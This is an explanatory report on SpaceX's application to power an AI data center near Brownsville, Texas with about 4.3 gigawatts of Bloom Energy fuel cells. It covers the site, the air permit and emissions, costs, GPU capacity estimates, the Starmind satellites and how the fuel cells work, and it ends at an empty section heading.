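# SpaceX's application to power its Starbase AI data center with 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells

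## What SpaceX has applied for and where it would be built

On 13 November 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, asked Texas regulators for an air permit for a fuel cell power plant. It would supply an artificial intelligence (AI) data center that SpaceX plans near Brownsville, at the southern tip of the state. The plant would use solid oxide fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. These turn gas into electricity through a high-temperature electrochemical reaction, without a flame. Their combined nameplate capacity, or maximum rated output, would be about 4.3 gigawatts (GW), according to *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

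The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues the state's air permits, had announced no decision by early December. *SpaceX's Ambitious AI Data Center Project at Starbase* (Kilgore, 2026) still described the application as submitted on 3 December. *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘”* (凤凰网科技, 2026), published a day earlier by the technology desk of the Chinese portal Ifeng, relayed a TechCrunch report that TCEQ had yet to rule.

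That story also puts the number of machines at more than 13,000, which is consistent with the capacity. Bloom sells its fuel cells in packaged units called Energy Servers and rates the current model at 325 kilowatts, so 4.3 GW would require about 13,230 units.

Some coverage has been imprecise about the application's size and date. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026), published on 1 December, gives 4 GW. The 0.3 GW difference amounts to more than 900 Energy Servers, or about two fifths of the gas-turbine plant that TCEQ has separately approved for SpaceX in the same place. *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives about 4.3 GW and attributes the figure to what SpaceX told TCEQ. SpaceX filed in mid-November, three days before TCEQ approved the turbines, though much of the coverage appeared in December.

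### Gigawatts, on-site power and air permits

A watt measures the rate at which something uses or produces energy. A microwave oven draws roughly a thousand watts, or one kilowatt. A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, so SpaceX's request is for about 4,300 MW. At full output, the plant would deliver 4.3 gigawatt-hours of energy in an hour and about 37,700 in a year. Investing.com compared the plant's capacity to that of more than four conventional nuclear reactors, and Voltgrid News repeated the comparison. Nameplate capacity is the maximum output, and a plant's operators may run it well below that.

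Most data centers buy electricity from a utility over the public grid. SpaceX would generate its own beside the computers, known as on-site or behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter. SpaceX would then have to secure fuel, provide backup when equipment fails and get emissions permits, work that a utility would otherwise do.

TCEQ applies the state's clean-air law and much of the federal one in Texas, and a company generally needs its authorization before building a new source of air pollution. Agency staff review what the equipment would emit and which rules apply. They do not decide whether the region needs a data center or whether the applicant can afford one and has a gas supplier. A permit does not require the applicant to build.

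SpaceX estimated in its application that the fuel cells would emit 57 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx), 188 tons of volatile organic compounds (VOC) and 245 tons of carbon monoxide (CO) a year, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网科技. The carbon monoxide figure has drawn the most attention because federal rules are looser for projects that emit less than 250 tons a year of a major pollutant.

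Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen react at high temperature, usually in a flame. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can make asthma worse. Volatile organic compounds are carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily. Some are toxic, but regulators count them mainly because they react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Carbon monoxide forms when the carbon in a fuel oxidizes only partway. It binds to hemoglobin and so reduces how much oxygen the blood carries. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone in outdoor air. It sets no such limit for volatile organic compounds as a group, so regulators control those at the source, through permits like this one.

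### The site

The best evidence suggests that the project would not be next to the launch tower by the beach, though news reports usually place it "at Starbase." This evidence comes from an earlier application, for gas turbines, which a consulting firm filed with TCEQ on SpaceX's behalf on 8 September. *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) reproduces parts of that application, which the local news site The 956 Report obtained and published.

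SpaceX called the site its "Boca Chica Facility" and gave coordinates in Cameron County, just north of Highway 4 (Boca Chica Boulevard) and near the Brownsville Ship Channel, roughly 13 miles west of its Starship launch pad. The long tract runs from the boulevard to the edge of the Port of Brownsville, where petroleum tank farms line the channel. The Rio Grande, which forms the Mexican border, is nearby. *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026) places the Starbase hub around 20 miles east of Brownsville, near Boca Chica Beach, but that is the location of the launch complex, not this tract.

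The name is confusing partly because the land changed cities in 2026. SpaceX had acquired 444.45 acres, about 0.7 square miles, inside Brownsville and asked the city to release them. Brownsville's commissioners voted unanimously to do so on a first reading on 21 August, according to Govly's summary of the *City Commission Special Meeting 08/21/26* (2026). They then voted for it again at a special meeting on a Saturday, according to *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX* from the radio station KURV. A SpaceX representative argued that the city provided no services to the parcel and that SpaceX could provide them faster and more cheaply.

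In return for Brownsville's release of the land, SpaceX agreed to put up to $220 million into water and wastewater projects, according to Garcia (2026) in *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land*. The release also took the land out of reach of a local moratorium on data centers, as KRGV reported in *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026). Ardary (2026), in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed from city*, also attributes the request for the boundary change to SpaceX.

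Starbase is also the name of a small city that has grown up around SpaceX's operations and had about 250 registered voters a year ago. On 21 September it annexed 7,133 acres, bringing its total to about 8,100 (Mosbrucker-Garza 2026, *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation*). The 444 acres most likely became part of Starbase through that annexation, and they were within the city limits by November (Greenwood 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). So the name "Starbase" is correct for the site if it refers to the city, though the launch site is a long drive away.

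The coordinates come from the turbine application. The evidence that the fuel cells would be on the same tract is weaker because it comes from news reports. Voltgrid News and 凤凰网科技 both treat the two plants as sharing a site. They are probably right, but the exact layout will matter when TCEQ considers whether to count the plants together.

### The $24 billion estimate

The $24 billion price given in most stories about the project comes from a tax document. On Friday 6 November, Starbase officials posted notice of a public hearing on a property-tax break for SpaceX. The company planned to "construct, own, and operate a gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility," according to the notice, quoted in *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026). SpaceX expected to invest around $24 billion in the initial stages, with possible expansion later,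 according to Greenwood.

The $24 billion figure is SpaceX's own estimate and covers only the first part of the project. Headlines have often omitted that qualification, as in Garcia (2026), *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*. EconoTimes, in *SpaceX Plans $24 Billion First Phase for Texas AI Power and Computing* (2026), found that SpaceX had described the investment as more than $24 billion in one instance and as at most $24 billion in another.

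It is unclear whether the $24 billion would pay for any fuel cells. City officials posted the notice a week before SpaceX applied for the fuel cells, and the phrase "gas-fired power plant" describes the turbines at least as well. Dividing $24 billion by 4.3 GW to get a cost per gigawatt could therefore combine the cost of one phase with the power supply of another.

Cameron County's commissioners voted three to two against going ahead with talks on a separate request for a full ten-year exemption from county property tax. Joey Lopez, one of the two who had wanted to see the figures first, told KRGV that the request was "dead," Edwards reported on 18 November. Starbase's own commission, two of whose three members work for SpaceX, will hold its hearing on the tax break on 9 December. Neither body rules on the air permit.

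### How the plans came out

The main steps, all in 2026, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | SpaceX buys xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company |
| 8 September | SpaceX applies to TCEQ for 35 gas turbines, about 748 MW in all |
| 6 November | Starbase officials post the notice that describes a power plant and "super-compute facility" |
| 13 November | SpaceX applies to TCEQ for about 4.3 GW of fuel cells |
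| 16 November | TCEQ approves the turbines |
| 30 November | Bloomberg reports the fuel-cell application |

SpaceX and xAI tied their merger to plans for data centers in space, but the purpose of the Brownsville site became clear only gradually. In the September application, SpaceX listed its primary business there as "Power Generation" and did not mention a data center. The only hint The 956 Report found was industry code 7374, which stands for computer processing and data preparation. The hearing notice then confirmed that the site would be used for computing. In the fuel-cell application, SpaceX told TCEQ that the facility would train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of satellites carrying AI computers.

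SpaceX applied for the fuel cells on Friday the 13th, one working day before it received permission for the turbines on Monday the 16th. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that TCEQ resumed permitting for data centers across the state that same Monday, and objects that the agency had not told the public.

The first news of the fuel-cell application came seventeen days after it was filed. Bloomberg obtained the application through a public records request, and most reports of its contents trace back to Bloomberg or TechCrunch. Other companies' projects have had similar gaps. Texas regulators have let AI data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice, as The Texas Tribune reported in *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026).

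### What remains undisclosed

Neither SpaceX nor Bloom has confirmed a supply contract. Bloom's shares rose more than 18% on 30 November, so investors seem to have treated the news as a sign of one. But a company applying for a permit names equipment it may install, and need not have ordered any of it. As Voltgrid News noted, the two companies have also given no price, financing or delivery dates.

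There is no public construction schedule for the fuel cells either. For the turbines, SpaceX listed the start of both construction and operation as "TBD." Fuel cells on this scale would need a large, steady supply of gas, but the accounts of the application that Voltgrid News checked don't mention a source.

Voltgrid News found no statement on whether the fuel cells would replace the turbines, add to them or serve a different phase. Some evidence suggests they would add to them. According to 凤凰网科技, SpaceX has argued that the two power projects are economically independent, and TechCrunch reported that eight of the turbines would stay to supply a data center with conventional chips. SpaceX's argument would be hard to make if one plant were meant to replace the other. However, its September application described a different end state, in which eight larger turbines with a combined 708 MW would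 replace the original 35. If those ran alongside the fuel cells, the site would have about 5 GW of generating capacity instead of 4.3 GW.

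## How much computing 4.3 gigawatts would run

Training an AI model for Starmind, the purpose SpaceX gave TCEQ, would take many thousands of processors working together, often for months. The satellites would run the finished model in orbit on solar power, so the fuel cells would power only computers on the ground. The application does not establish that the fuel cells would supply all of the site's electricity, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026).

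### The chips

The site would house specialized chips that SpaceX is designing for its satellites, and models trained there would later run on the same chips in orbit, according to *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's story. Using the same chips would save engineers from adapting each model to different hardware, but it isn't necessary, since developers often train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

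That account is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's other statements. On the company's second-quarter earnings call, Musk described the Starmind computer as a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 optimized for orbit, and said SpaceX would install the same design on the ground, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. SpaceX also said it would build exclusively on Nvidia technology. But its product page, *Starmind*, describes the satellites as "AI chip vendor agnostic" and mentions plans to make its own advanced chips in a factory shared with Tesla. SpaceX may plan to use Nvidia's chips first and its own later. It has given no power figures for its own chips, so any estimate of how many chips the plant could run has to start from Nvidia's.

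The estimates below leave out the eight turbines that, according to 凤凰网科技, would power a data center with conventional chips. If all 35 turbines are about the same size, those eight would supply roughly 170 MW, equal to 4% of the fuel cells' capacity.

### Starmind

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of orbital data centers, on 25 November, twelve days after SpaceX applied for the fuel cells. The license allows up to a million satellites and requires SpaceX to deploy all of them by 2040 (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026). The satellites would measure 70 to 75 meters and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell told investors in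 October that launches would begin in 2027, according to a Chinese text of the call (金融界, *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). To finish by the end of 2040, SpaceX would have to launch an average of about 200 satellites a day.

SpaceX lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts (kW) per satellite, with a peak of 150 kW. The planned network of a million satellites would therefore use 120 GW, the total given in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). The Brownsville fuel cells could generate enough power for the computing load of about 36,000 satellites, which is a lot of capacity for training but less than 4% of the planned network.

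The FCC approved the network over the objections of Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026).

Others doubt that computing in orbit would pay. Launching a satellite can cost around $1,000 per kilogram, and Google thinks the price must fall to $200 before orbital data centers begin to make sense, according to Michigan Public (2026). At the 70 kW per ton SpaceX gives for its satellites, a gigawatt would weigh about 14,300 tons and cost $14 billion to launch at today's price, or $3 billion at Google's. Boon Ooi, a semiconductor researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Fortune (2026) in February that a gigawatt would also take about a square kilometer of solar panels, "extremely heavy and very expensive to launch." The area is more likely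 two to four square kilometers, because sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 GW per square kilometer and panels convert only part of it.

These doubts bear on how long SpaceX would need the power plant for its stated purpose. If Starmind were late or much smaller than planned, SpaceX could still use the Brownsville computers for other work or rent them out. Musk has said he expects most of the company's computing to go to running models or to outside customers.

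### From gigawatts to GPUs

A plant with a nameplate capacity of 4.3 GW can't deliver all of that to GPUs. Some fuel cell units will be down for maintenance or repair at any time, and a site that makes its own power needs spares to cover them. Cooling, pumps and electrical losses also use some of the power. Dividing the remaining power by the amount each GPU needs gives the number of GPUs the plant can run.

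Two published figures give similar values for the power per GPU. SpaceX's figure of 150 kW peak power per satellite works out at 2.1 kW per GPU if each satellite carries one 72-GPU computer. That includes each GPU's share of the other electronics. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis of SpaceX's plans by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, assumes that a gigawatt of Nvidia's current GB300 systems rents for about $12 billion a year, at $3 per GPU-hour. One GPU costs $26,280 a year at that rate, so $12 billion would rent about 457,000 GPUs, or one for every 2.2 kW.

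The table uses 2.2 kW. The allowances for spare units and overhead are assumptions, since SpaceX has published neither.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 4,300 MW | 4,300 MW |
| Share held as spare | 20% | 5% |
| Power left for the site | 3,440 MW | 4,085 MW |
| Overhead, as a share of computing load | 30% | 10% |
| Power left for computing | about 2,650 MW | about 3,710 MW |
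| GPUs at 2.2 kW each | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |

A 5% reserve might be enough because the plant would consist of more than 13,000 small units, so one failure would remove only 325 kW. A 20% reserve would be more prudent for a site with no other source of power. Overhead of 10% would require efficient liquid cooling, which is harder to achieve in Brownsville's heat. The estimate ignores rapid swings in computing load, though batteries can absorb short ones.

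Figures for other data centers give a similar range. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would have up to 5 GW for roughly 2 million GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. At that ratio, 2.5 kW per GPU including overhead, 4.3 GW would run about 1.7 million GPUs. The same article lists nearly 2 GW and 555,000 GPUs for Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data center in Memphis. That is 3.6 kW per GPU, which would let the Brownsville plant run about 1.2 million. The Colossus ratio is probably too high, because the 2 GW seems to include power for GPUs that SpaceX had not yet installed.

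The estimate depends most on which chip is used. If each chip in Brownsville needed 3 kW, the plant would power between 0.9 million and 1.2 million chips.

### Comparison with other AI campuses

Most of the largest figures for AI campuses are for planned capacity. SpaceX's two Colossus sites in Memphis together provided about 1 GW of computing power in July, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX counted 1.4 GW across the whole company at the end of June, so the figure of nearly 2 GW for Colossus 2 alone is most likely its planned size.

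| Campus or company | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus sites, Memphis | about 1 GW | running in July 2026 |
| All SpaceX computing | 1.4 GW | installed at the end of June 2026 |
| All SpaceX computing | 2.5 to 3 GW | Musk's October forecast for the end of 2026 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | up to 2.45 GW | planned |
| Brownsville fuel cells | about 4.3 GW | permit requested |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | up to 5 GW | planned, with the first 2 GW by 2030 |

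SpaceX's totals in the table count computing capacity, while the Brownsville figure is the power plant's generating capacity. Spares and overhead would leave Brownsville about 2.65 to 3.7 GW for computing. That is still about as much as, or more than, Musk expected the whole company to have at the end of 2026.

Project Jupiter's planned equipment is the closest match to Starbase's. Oracle (2026) announced in April that Bloom fuel cells would supply all of the campus's power, replacing the gas turbines and diesel generators in an earlier design. SpaceX has applied for about 75% more capacity than Jupiter's maximum.

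SpaceX's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies the Memphis computers, grew quickly, from 27 turbines and about 495 MW in February to 69 turbines and more than 1.2 GW in July, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. At that pace, 4.3 GW would take about two and a half years. Installing fuel cells could be faster or slower, depending largely on how quickly Bloom can deliver them.

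### A first phase, a full build-out or permit room

SpaceX probably does not need 4.3 GW for the first phase. The largest training cluster it has announced would have 440,000 Vera Rubin units, and Musk said in October that he wanted it finished by the end of the second quarter. If each unit is one GPU drawing 2.2 kW, the cluster would need 1.1 to 1.6 GW of nameplate capacity under the assumptions in the table, or about a quarter to a little over a third of what SpaceX has requested.

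The $24 billion that SpaceX estimates for the initial stages would also buy far less than 4.3 GW of AI capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of building AI capacity at $50 billion per gigawatt, so $24 billion would buy about half a gigawatt. Hyperion's budget of over $100 billion for 5 GW implies a lower cost of at least $20 billion per gigawatt, at which $24 billion would buy no more than 1.2 GW.

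A full build-out is more plausible. Musk said in October that he was fairly confident of adding 10 GW of computing in 2027, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had already judged a similar target realistic in August. Musk also expected SpaceX to install about 200,000 GB300 chips a month for the rest of 2026. At that rate, filling the Brownsville site would take six to nine months of the company's entire supply. That would be a very large commitment to one site, but a possible one given Musk's targets.

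The stated purpose fits a full build-out less well. Musk expects only about 10% of SpaceX's computing to go to training its Grok models in the long run. If the company reached 13 GW at the end of 2027, as he forecast, that share would be 1.3 GW. The Starmind model may need separate training, but only an extraordinary project would occupy the whole site. A site this large seems more likely to eventually do other work as well.

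SpaceX also has good reasons to ask for more capacity than it currently plans to use. Musk has said the company will deliberately build more power and cooling than its GPUs need, because GPUs cost far more and he doesn't want them sitting idle for lack of electricity. He described a set of projects totaling 20 GW by the end of 2027 and expected about a quarter of that capacity to be late. Brownsville could be one of those projects, in which case SpaceX would want the permit even if it wasn't sure of building the whole plant.

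*Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas's incoming governor has promised a longer pause on data center permits and that developers are trying to get theirs first. This gives developers another reason to apply now for everything they might want later.

The carbon monoxide estimate, 5 tons under the 250-ton limit, is the strongest hint that SpaceX is reserving room. If emissions rise in proportion to capacity, about 90 MW more would reach the limit, so 4.3 GW is nearly the largest plant that would fit below it. SpaceX may have started from the limit and worked back to the number of fuel cells, but it could equally have chosen the capacity first and then proposed an emission rate low enough to stay under the limit.

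The 4.3 GW figure looks like a ceiling for the finished site, with a much smaller first phase. The best evidence that SpaceX intends to reach it would be a firm Bloom order with delivery dates, especially one covering most of the 13,000 units. A gas contract or pipeline sized for the full plant would also suggest a full build-out, since SpaceX would have to pay for much of that capacity even if it went unused. Building plans would show how much floor space and cooling the computers would have. If those plans covered only a few hundred megawatts and SpaceX had options on the rest, it more likely applied for 4.3 GW to leave room in the permit to expand.

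## How the fuel cells work and why a developer would choose them

A solid oxide fuel cell and a gas turbine use the same fuel and produce mainly carbon dioxide and water. The turbine burns the gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator, while the fuel cell keeps gas and air on opposite sides of a thin ceramic layer. Oxygen crosses the layer to reach the fuel. Their reaction releases electrons, which flow through an outside circuit as electric current.

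### From natural gas to electricity

The gas must first be cleaned because it contains a little sulfur, which damages the nickel in the cells. Some of the sulfur comes from the odorant that gas companies add so people can smell leaks. In the 325-kilowatt Energy Server, a fuel processing module removes impurities and sends the gas to six power modules, according to Bloom Energy's product brochure (2025).

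Inside the power modules, methane, the main component of natural gas, reacts with steam over a hot catalyst. Engineers call this step reforming:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Some of the carbon monoxide then reacts with steam to form carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. Reforming absorbs heat, which the cells supply, since their core runs above 800°C.

Each cell has three layers. At the cathode, on the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become oxygen ions:

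O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The middle layer is the electrolyte, usually a ceramic based on zirconium oxide. Its crystal structure has gaps where oxygen atoms are missing, and at high temperature the ions hop from gap to gap. Electrons cannot follow. At the anode, on the fuel side, the ions react with the reformed gas and release electrons:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

The electrons return to the cathode through the outside circuit and do electrical work on the way. Overall, each molecule of methane yields one molecule of carbon dioxide and two of water, as burning it would. The cells also make the steam for reforming, so the unit needs outside water only at start-up.

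Efficiency depends largely on voltage. If all of methane's chemical energy became electricity, each cell would produce about 1.04 volts. A working cell produces perhaps 0.8 volts, and the rest of the energy becomes heat. The cell must also leave some fuel unused, because the anode would oxidize without enough fuel. A cell that runs at 0.8 volts and uses 85% of its fuel converts about 65% of the fuel's energy to electricity, before losses in the electronics.

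Since one cell produces less than a volt, manufacturers connect many in series to form a stack. The stacks produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current that most buildings use. Computer chips run on direct current, so a data center normally converts the power back. Bloom Energy has promoted an 800-volt direct-current supply that skips some of these conversions, claiming 35% lower capital cost and an efficiency gain of up to 10%. It is unknown whether SpaceX would use it.

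### What comes out of the exhaust

A fuel cell's core is much cooler than a gas flame, which can exceed 1,500°C, so the nitrogen in the air passes along the cathode almost unchanged. The small amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) emitted comes mainly from burning the leftover fuel after it leaves the cells. This fuel doesn't burn completely, so a little carbon monoxide and some organic compounds escape.

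Nearly every carbon atom in the fuel ends up as CO₂ whether or not the fuel burns, so only higher efficiency reduces the CO₂ emitted per unit of electricity.

The data sheet from Bloom Energy (2026) gives these figures for the current unit:

| Measure | 325-kilowatt Energy Server |
|---|---|
| Electrical efficiency | 65% to 53% |
| Heat rate | 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kilowatt-hour |
| Water | none in normal operation |
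| Noise | under 65 decibels at 10 feet |
| NOx | 0.003 pounds per megawatt-hour |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.013 pounds per megawatt-hour |
| VOC | 0.01 pounds per megawatt-hour |
| Carbon dioxide | 679 to 833 pounds per megawatt-hour |
| Footprint | 29 feet 5 inches by 4 feet 4 inches |
| Weight | 28,745 pounds |

Heat rate is the fuel energy needed for each kilowatt-hour, so lower is better. The heat rate includes the energy that escapes as water vapor, but the efficiency figures leave it out. With that energy included, efficiency ranges from about 59% to 48%. The noise figure is for one unit. Doubling the number of equally loud machines at the same distance adds about three decibels, so noise at the edge of a 13,000-unit plant would depend on its layout.

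California's air regulator has certified the model, which gives the emission figures some outside support. The figures are much lower than the limits for an older 200-kilowatt model, for which Bloom Energy promised less than 0.05 pounds of carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour. The stated efficiency range is the same for both models.

Claims about particulate matter, or fine particles, are harder to reconcile. A catalog entry hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, describes Bloom's exhaust as having none. But the New Mexico Environment Department's draft *New Source Review Permit* (2026) would allow Project Jupiter's fuel cells to emit 75.4 tons a year, about twice the plant's NOx. That figure is a permitted maximum and may include a generous margin, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that particle emissions are zero.

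### Aging and stack replacement

Fuel cells wear out even though they have few moving parts. Nickel particles in the anode clump together, leaving less surface for reactions, and chromium from nearby steel can contaminate the cathode. Heating and cooling can crack the ceramic or its seals. As resistance rises, each cell produces less voltage at the same current. Up to a limit, the operator can maintain power by drawing more current and feeding in more gas, but efficiency falls. Beyond that limit, output falls too.

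The best long-term laboratory result comes from the Jülich research center in Germany, where a small stack ran for more than 100,000 hours and lost about 0.5% of its voltage per thousand hours. At that rate, a stack running continuously would lose about 4% of its voltage in a year and about a fifth in five years. Jülich's stack ran under steady laboratory conditions and differed in design from Bloom's, so the result shows that fuel cells of this type can last for years, but not how long Bloom's units last.

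Bloom's own figures also suggest that efficiency declines substantially. Its brochure gives a lifetime average of 54%, close to the bottom of the 65% to 53% range. The 65% figure therefore probably describes new equipment, and a buyer should budget for gas using an efficiency closer to 54%.

New Mexico's draft permit for Project Jupiter provides another check on efficiency. It would limit the project to 136,782 million cubic feet of gas and about 21.6 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which implies an average efficiency of about 58% if the gas has ordinary heat content. The permit's greenhouse gas estimate implies 54%. At an average efficiency of 53%, the project could generate only about 92% of the permitted electricity before reaching the gas limit. These are planning figures, and several years of measurements from a large Bloom plant would be much better evidence.

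Bloom's stacks have typically lasted around five years, so a plant meant to run for twenty would need to replace each one about three times. With six power modules per unit, a 4.3 GW plant would have roughly 79,000 modules, and replacing them all every five years would mean replacing more than 40 a day. Bloom handles maintenance itself and offers service agreements, which would move much of the technical risk from SpaceX to Bloom, though SpaceX would still depend on Bloom to keep making replacements.

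### Following the load of AI training

Thousands of GPUs work in step to train a large AI model. They calculate, then pause to exchange results. Power demand drops during each pause, and it can also drop suddenly when a job stops or saves its progress.

In slides for the Texas grid operator, Tesla (2025) described power swings of up to 90% of full load. Some took one to ten seconds per cycle, and others repeated 5 to 30 times a second. On a site without a grid connection, such swings can push generators outside their specifications. Tesla has an interest in emphasizing this problem because it sells batteries to address it, but the basic mechanism follows from how AI training works.

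A fuel cell can change its current almost instantly if enough fuel is already at the anode. Delivering and reforming more gas takes longer, typically seconds to minutes, and drawing current faster than fuel arrives can damage the cell. Large changes in output also change the cell's temperature, which strains the ceramic. A cold unit needs hours to heat up. Bloom sells an off-grid version that adjusts to a site's load, but its brochure doesn't list a ramp rate (how fast output can change).

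A developer would sensibly run the fuel cells fairly steadily and use batteries to cover the difference between their output and the GPUs' demand. The batteries charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when the GPUs resume. Tesla reported that its Megapack, a container-sized battery, can remove more than 70% of the variation. Capacitors in the computer racks can handle some of the fastest swings, and software can give the GPUs filler work so that demand doesn't fall as far.

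For smoothing swings in demand, a battery's power matters more than how much energy it stores. If a 3 GW computing load swung by 90% every ten seconds, the batteries would have to supply or absorb about 1.35 GW, but only for five seconds at a time, which takes less than 2 megawatt-hours. A single Megapack stores nearly 4 megawatt-hours but delivers only about 2 MW, so the site would need roughly 700 of them. This is close to a worst case, since a large site would probably run several computing jobs whose swings partly cancel out.

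### The Megapacks already at the site

SpaceX has installed more than $250 million of Megapacks at the data center site, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX встановила акумулятори Tesla Megapack на понад $250 млн для нового дата-центру* (2026). The Ukrainian site credits the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which drew on an X post by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor who shared recent photographs. It cites no confirmation from SpaceX or Tesla. The photographs are good evidence that batteries have arrived, but the dollar value looks like an outside estimate.

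The purchase would be in line with SpaceX's earlier ones. Electrek (2026) reported that the company disclosed previous Megapack purchases in the filing for its share offering, and that xAI had already installed 168 units at its Memphis computing site. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* describes a July satellite image showing 720 units there.

At an assumed $1 million each, $250 million would buy about 250 Megapacks, which would deliver around 500 MW and store about 1 gigawatt-hour. That is enough to smooth severe swings in a training load of about 1.1 GW, so the batteries would suit the 748 MW turbine plant well. They could not do the same for 4.3 GW of fuel cells if the whole site ran one synchronized job. SpaceX would have good reason to buy the batteries for the turbines alone, so they are weak evidence that it will build the fuel cells.

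### The alternatives

SpaceX could connect to the grid or generate power with turbines, engines or fuel cells. The table gives rough ranges typical of recent US projects, but the figures for the fuel cells' efficiency and NOx emissions come from Bloom's data sheet. None of the figures is a quote for Brownsville, and high demand has made prices and waiting times unstable.

| Option | Time to get power | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency | NOx, pounds per megawatt-hour | Land per gigawatt |
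|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 3 to 7 years at this scale | depends on new lines | depends on the grid's plants | none on site | substations and line routes |
| Simple-cycle turbines | months if rented, 2 to 5 years if new | $1,000 to $2,000 | 33% to 42% | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 30 acres |
| Combined-cycle plant | 5 to 7 years | $2,000 to $3,000 | 58% to 64% | about 0.05 | 20 to 50 acres |
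| Gas engines | 1 to 3 years | $1,500 to $2,500 | 42% to 50% | 0.15 to 1.5 | 20 to 40 acres |
| Fuel cells | months for a first block, longer for gigawatts | $3,000 or more | 53% to 65% | 0.003 | 20 to 40 acres |

A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam that drives a second turbine. The lower NOx figures for turbines and engines are for those with catalysts that clean the exhaust.

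A grid connection would spare SpaceX from running a power plant, but Brownsville is at the far end of the Texas grid, and 4.3 GW is probably more than the whole Rio Grande Valley uses at its peak. SpaceX is willing to use the grid elsewhere. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the company's plans for Texas and Arizona include a gas plant and 6 GW of grid power. The 6 GW is presumably for Arizona, because the Brownsville turbines would have no grid connection.

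Combined-cycle plants are the best alternative to fuel cells on fuel use and carbon dioxide. At 60% efficiency, a combined-cycle plant emits about 740 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while fuel cells emit about 820 at Bloom's lifetime average. Fuel cells emit far less than simple-cycle turbines, which emit nearly 1,200 pounds at 38% efficiency. But a developer that could wait for a combined-cycle plant would have no climate reason to prefer aging fuel cells.

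Lower fuel use also offsets only part of the fuel cells' extra cost. With gas at $3.50 per million Btu, fuel cells at 54% efficiency would use about $10 less gas per megawatt-hour than simple-cycle turbines at 38%, saving about $390 million over a year at 4.3 GW. If the fuel cells cost $3,000 per kilowatt and the turbines $1,500, a federal tax credit worth 30% of the cost of qualifying fuel cells would reduce the difference to $600 per kilowatt, or about $2.6 billion for the plant. The fuel savings would take between six and seven years to cover that difference, and many stacks would need replacing before then.

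Air permits are a stronger reason to choose fuel cells. At full output all year, a combined-cycle plant of the same size would emit about 940 tons of NOx even with good controls, and simple-cycle turbines would emit about 1,900. Both are far above the 250-ton limit, while SpaceX's application lists 57 tons. Of the on-site options, only fuel cells could plausibly reach this size without exceeding the limit.

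Delivery time could be another advantage. Bloom ships the units on pre-wired skids, and a site can start using the first ones while crews install the rest. Small units also make it easier to add power as GPUs arrive. These advantages shrink if Bloom can't make enough units or if permitting takes longer than installation.

Land use is unlikely to determine whether the developer chooses fuel cells. The fuel cells alone would cover about 39 acres of the 444-acre tract. Access lanes, pipes and electrical equipment might double or triple that area, although Bloom also offers a vertical arrangement for tight sites.

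### Bloom's record at large scale

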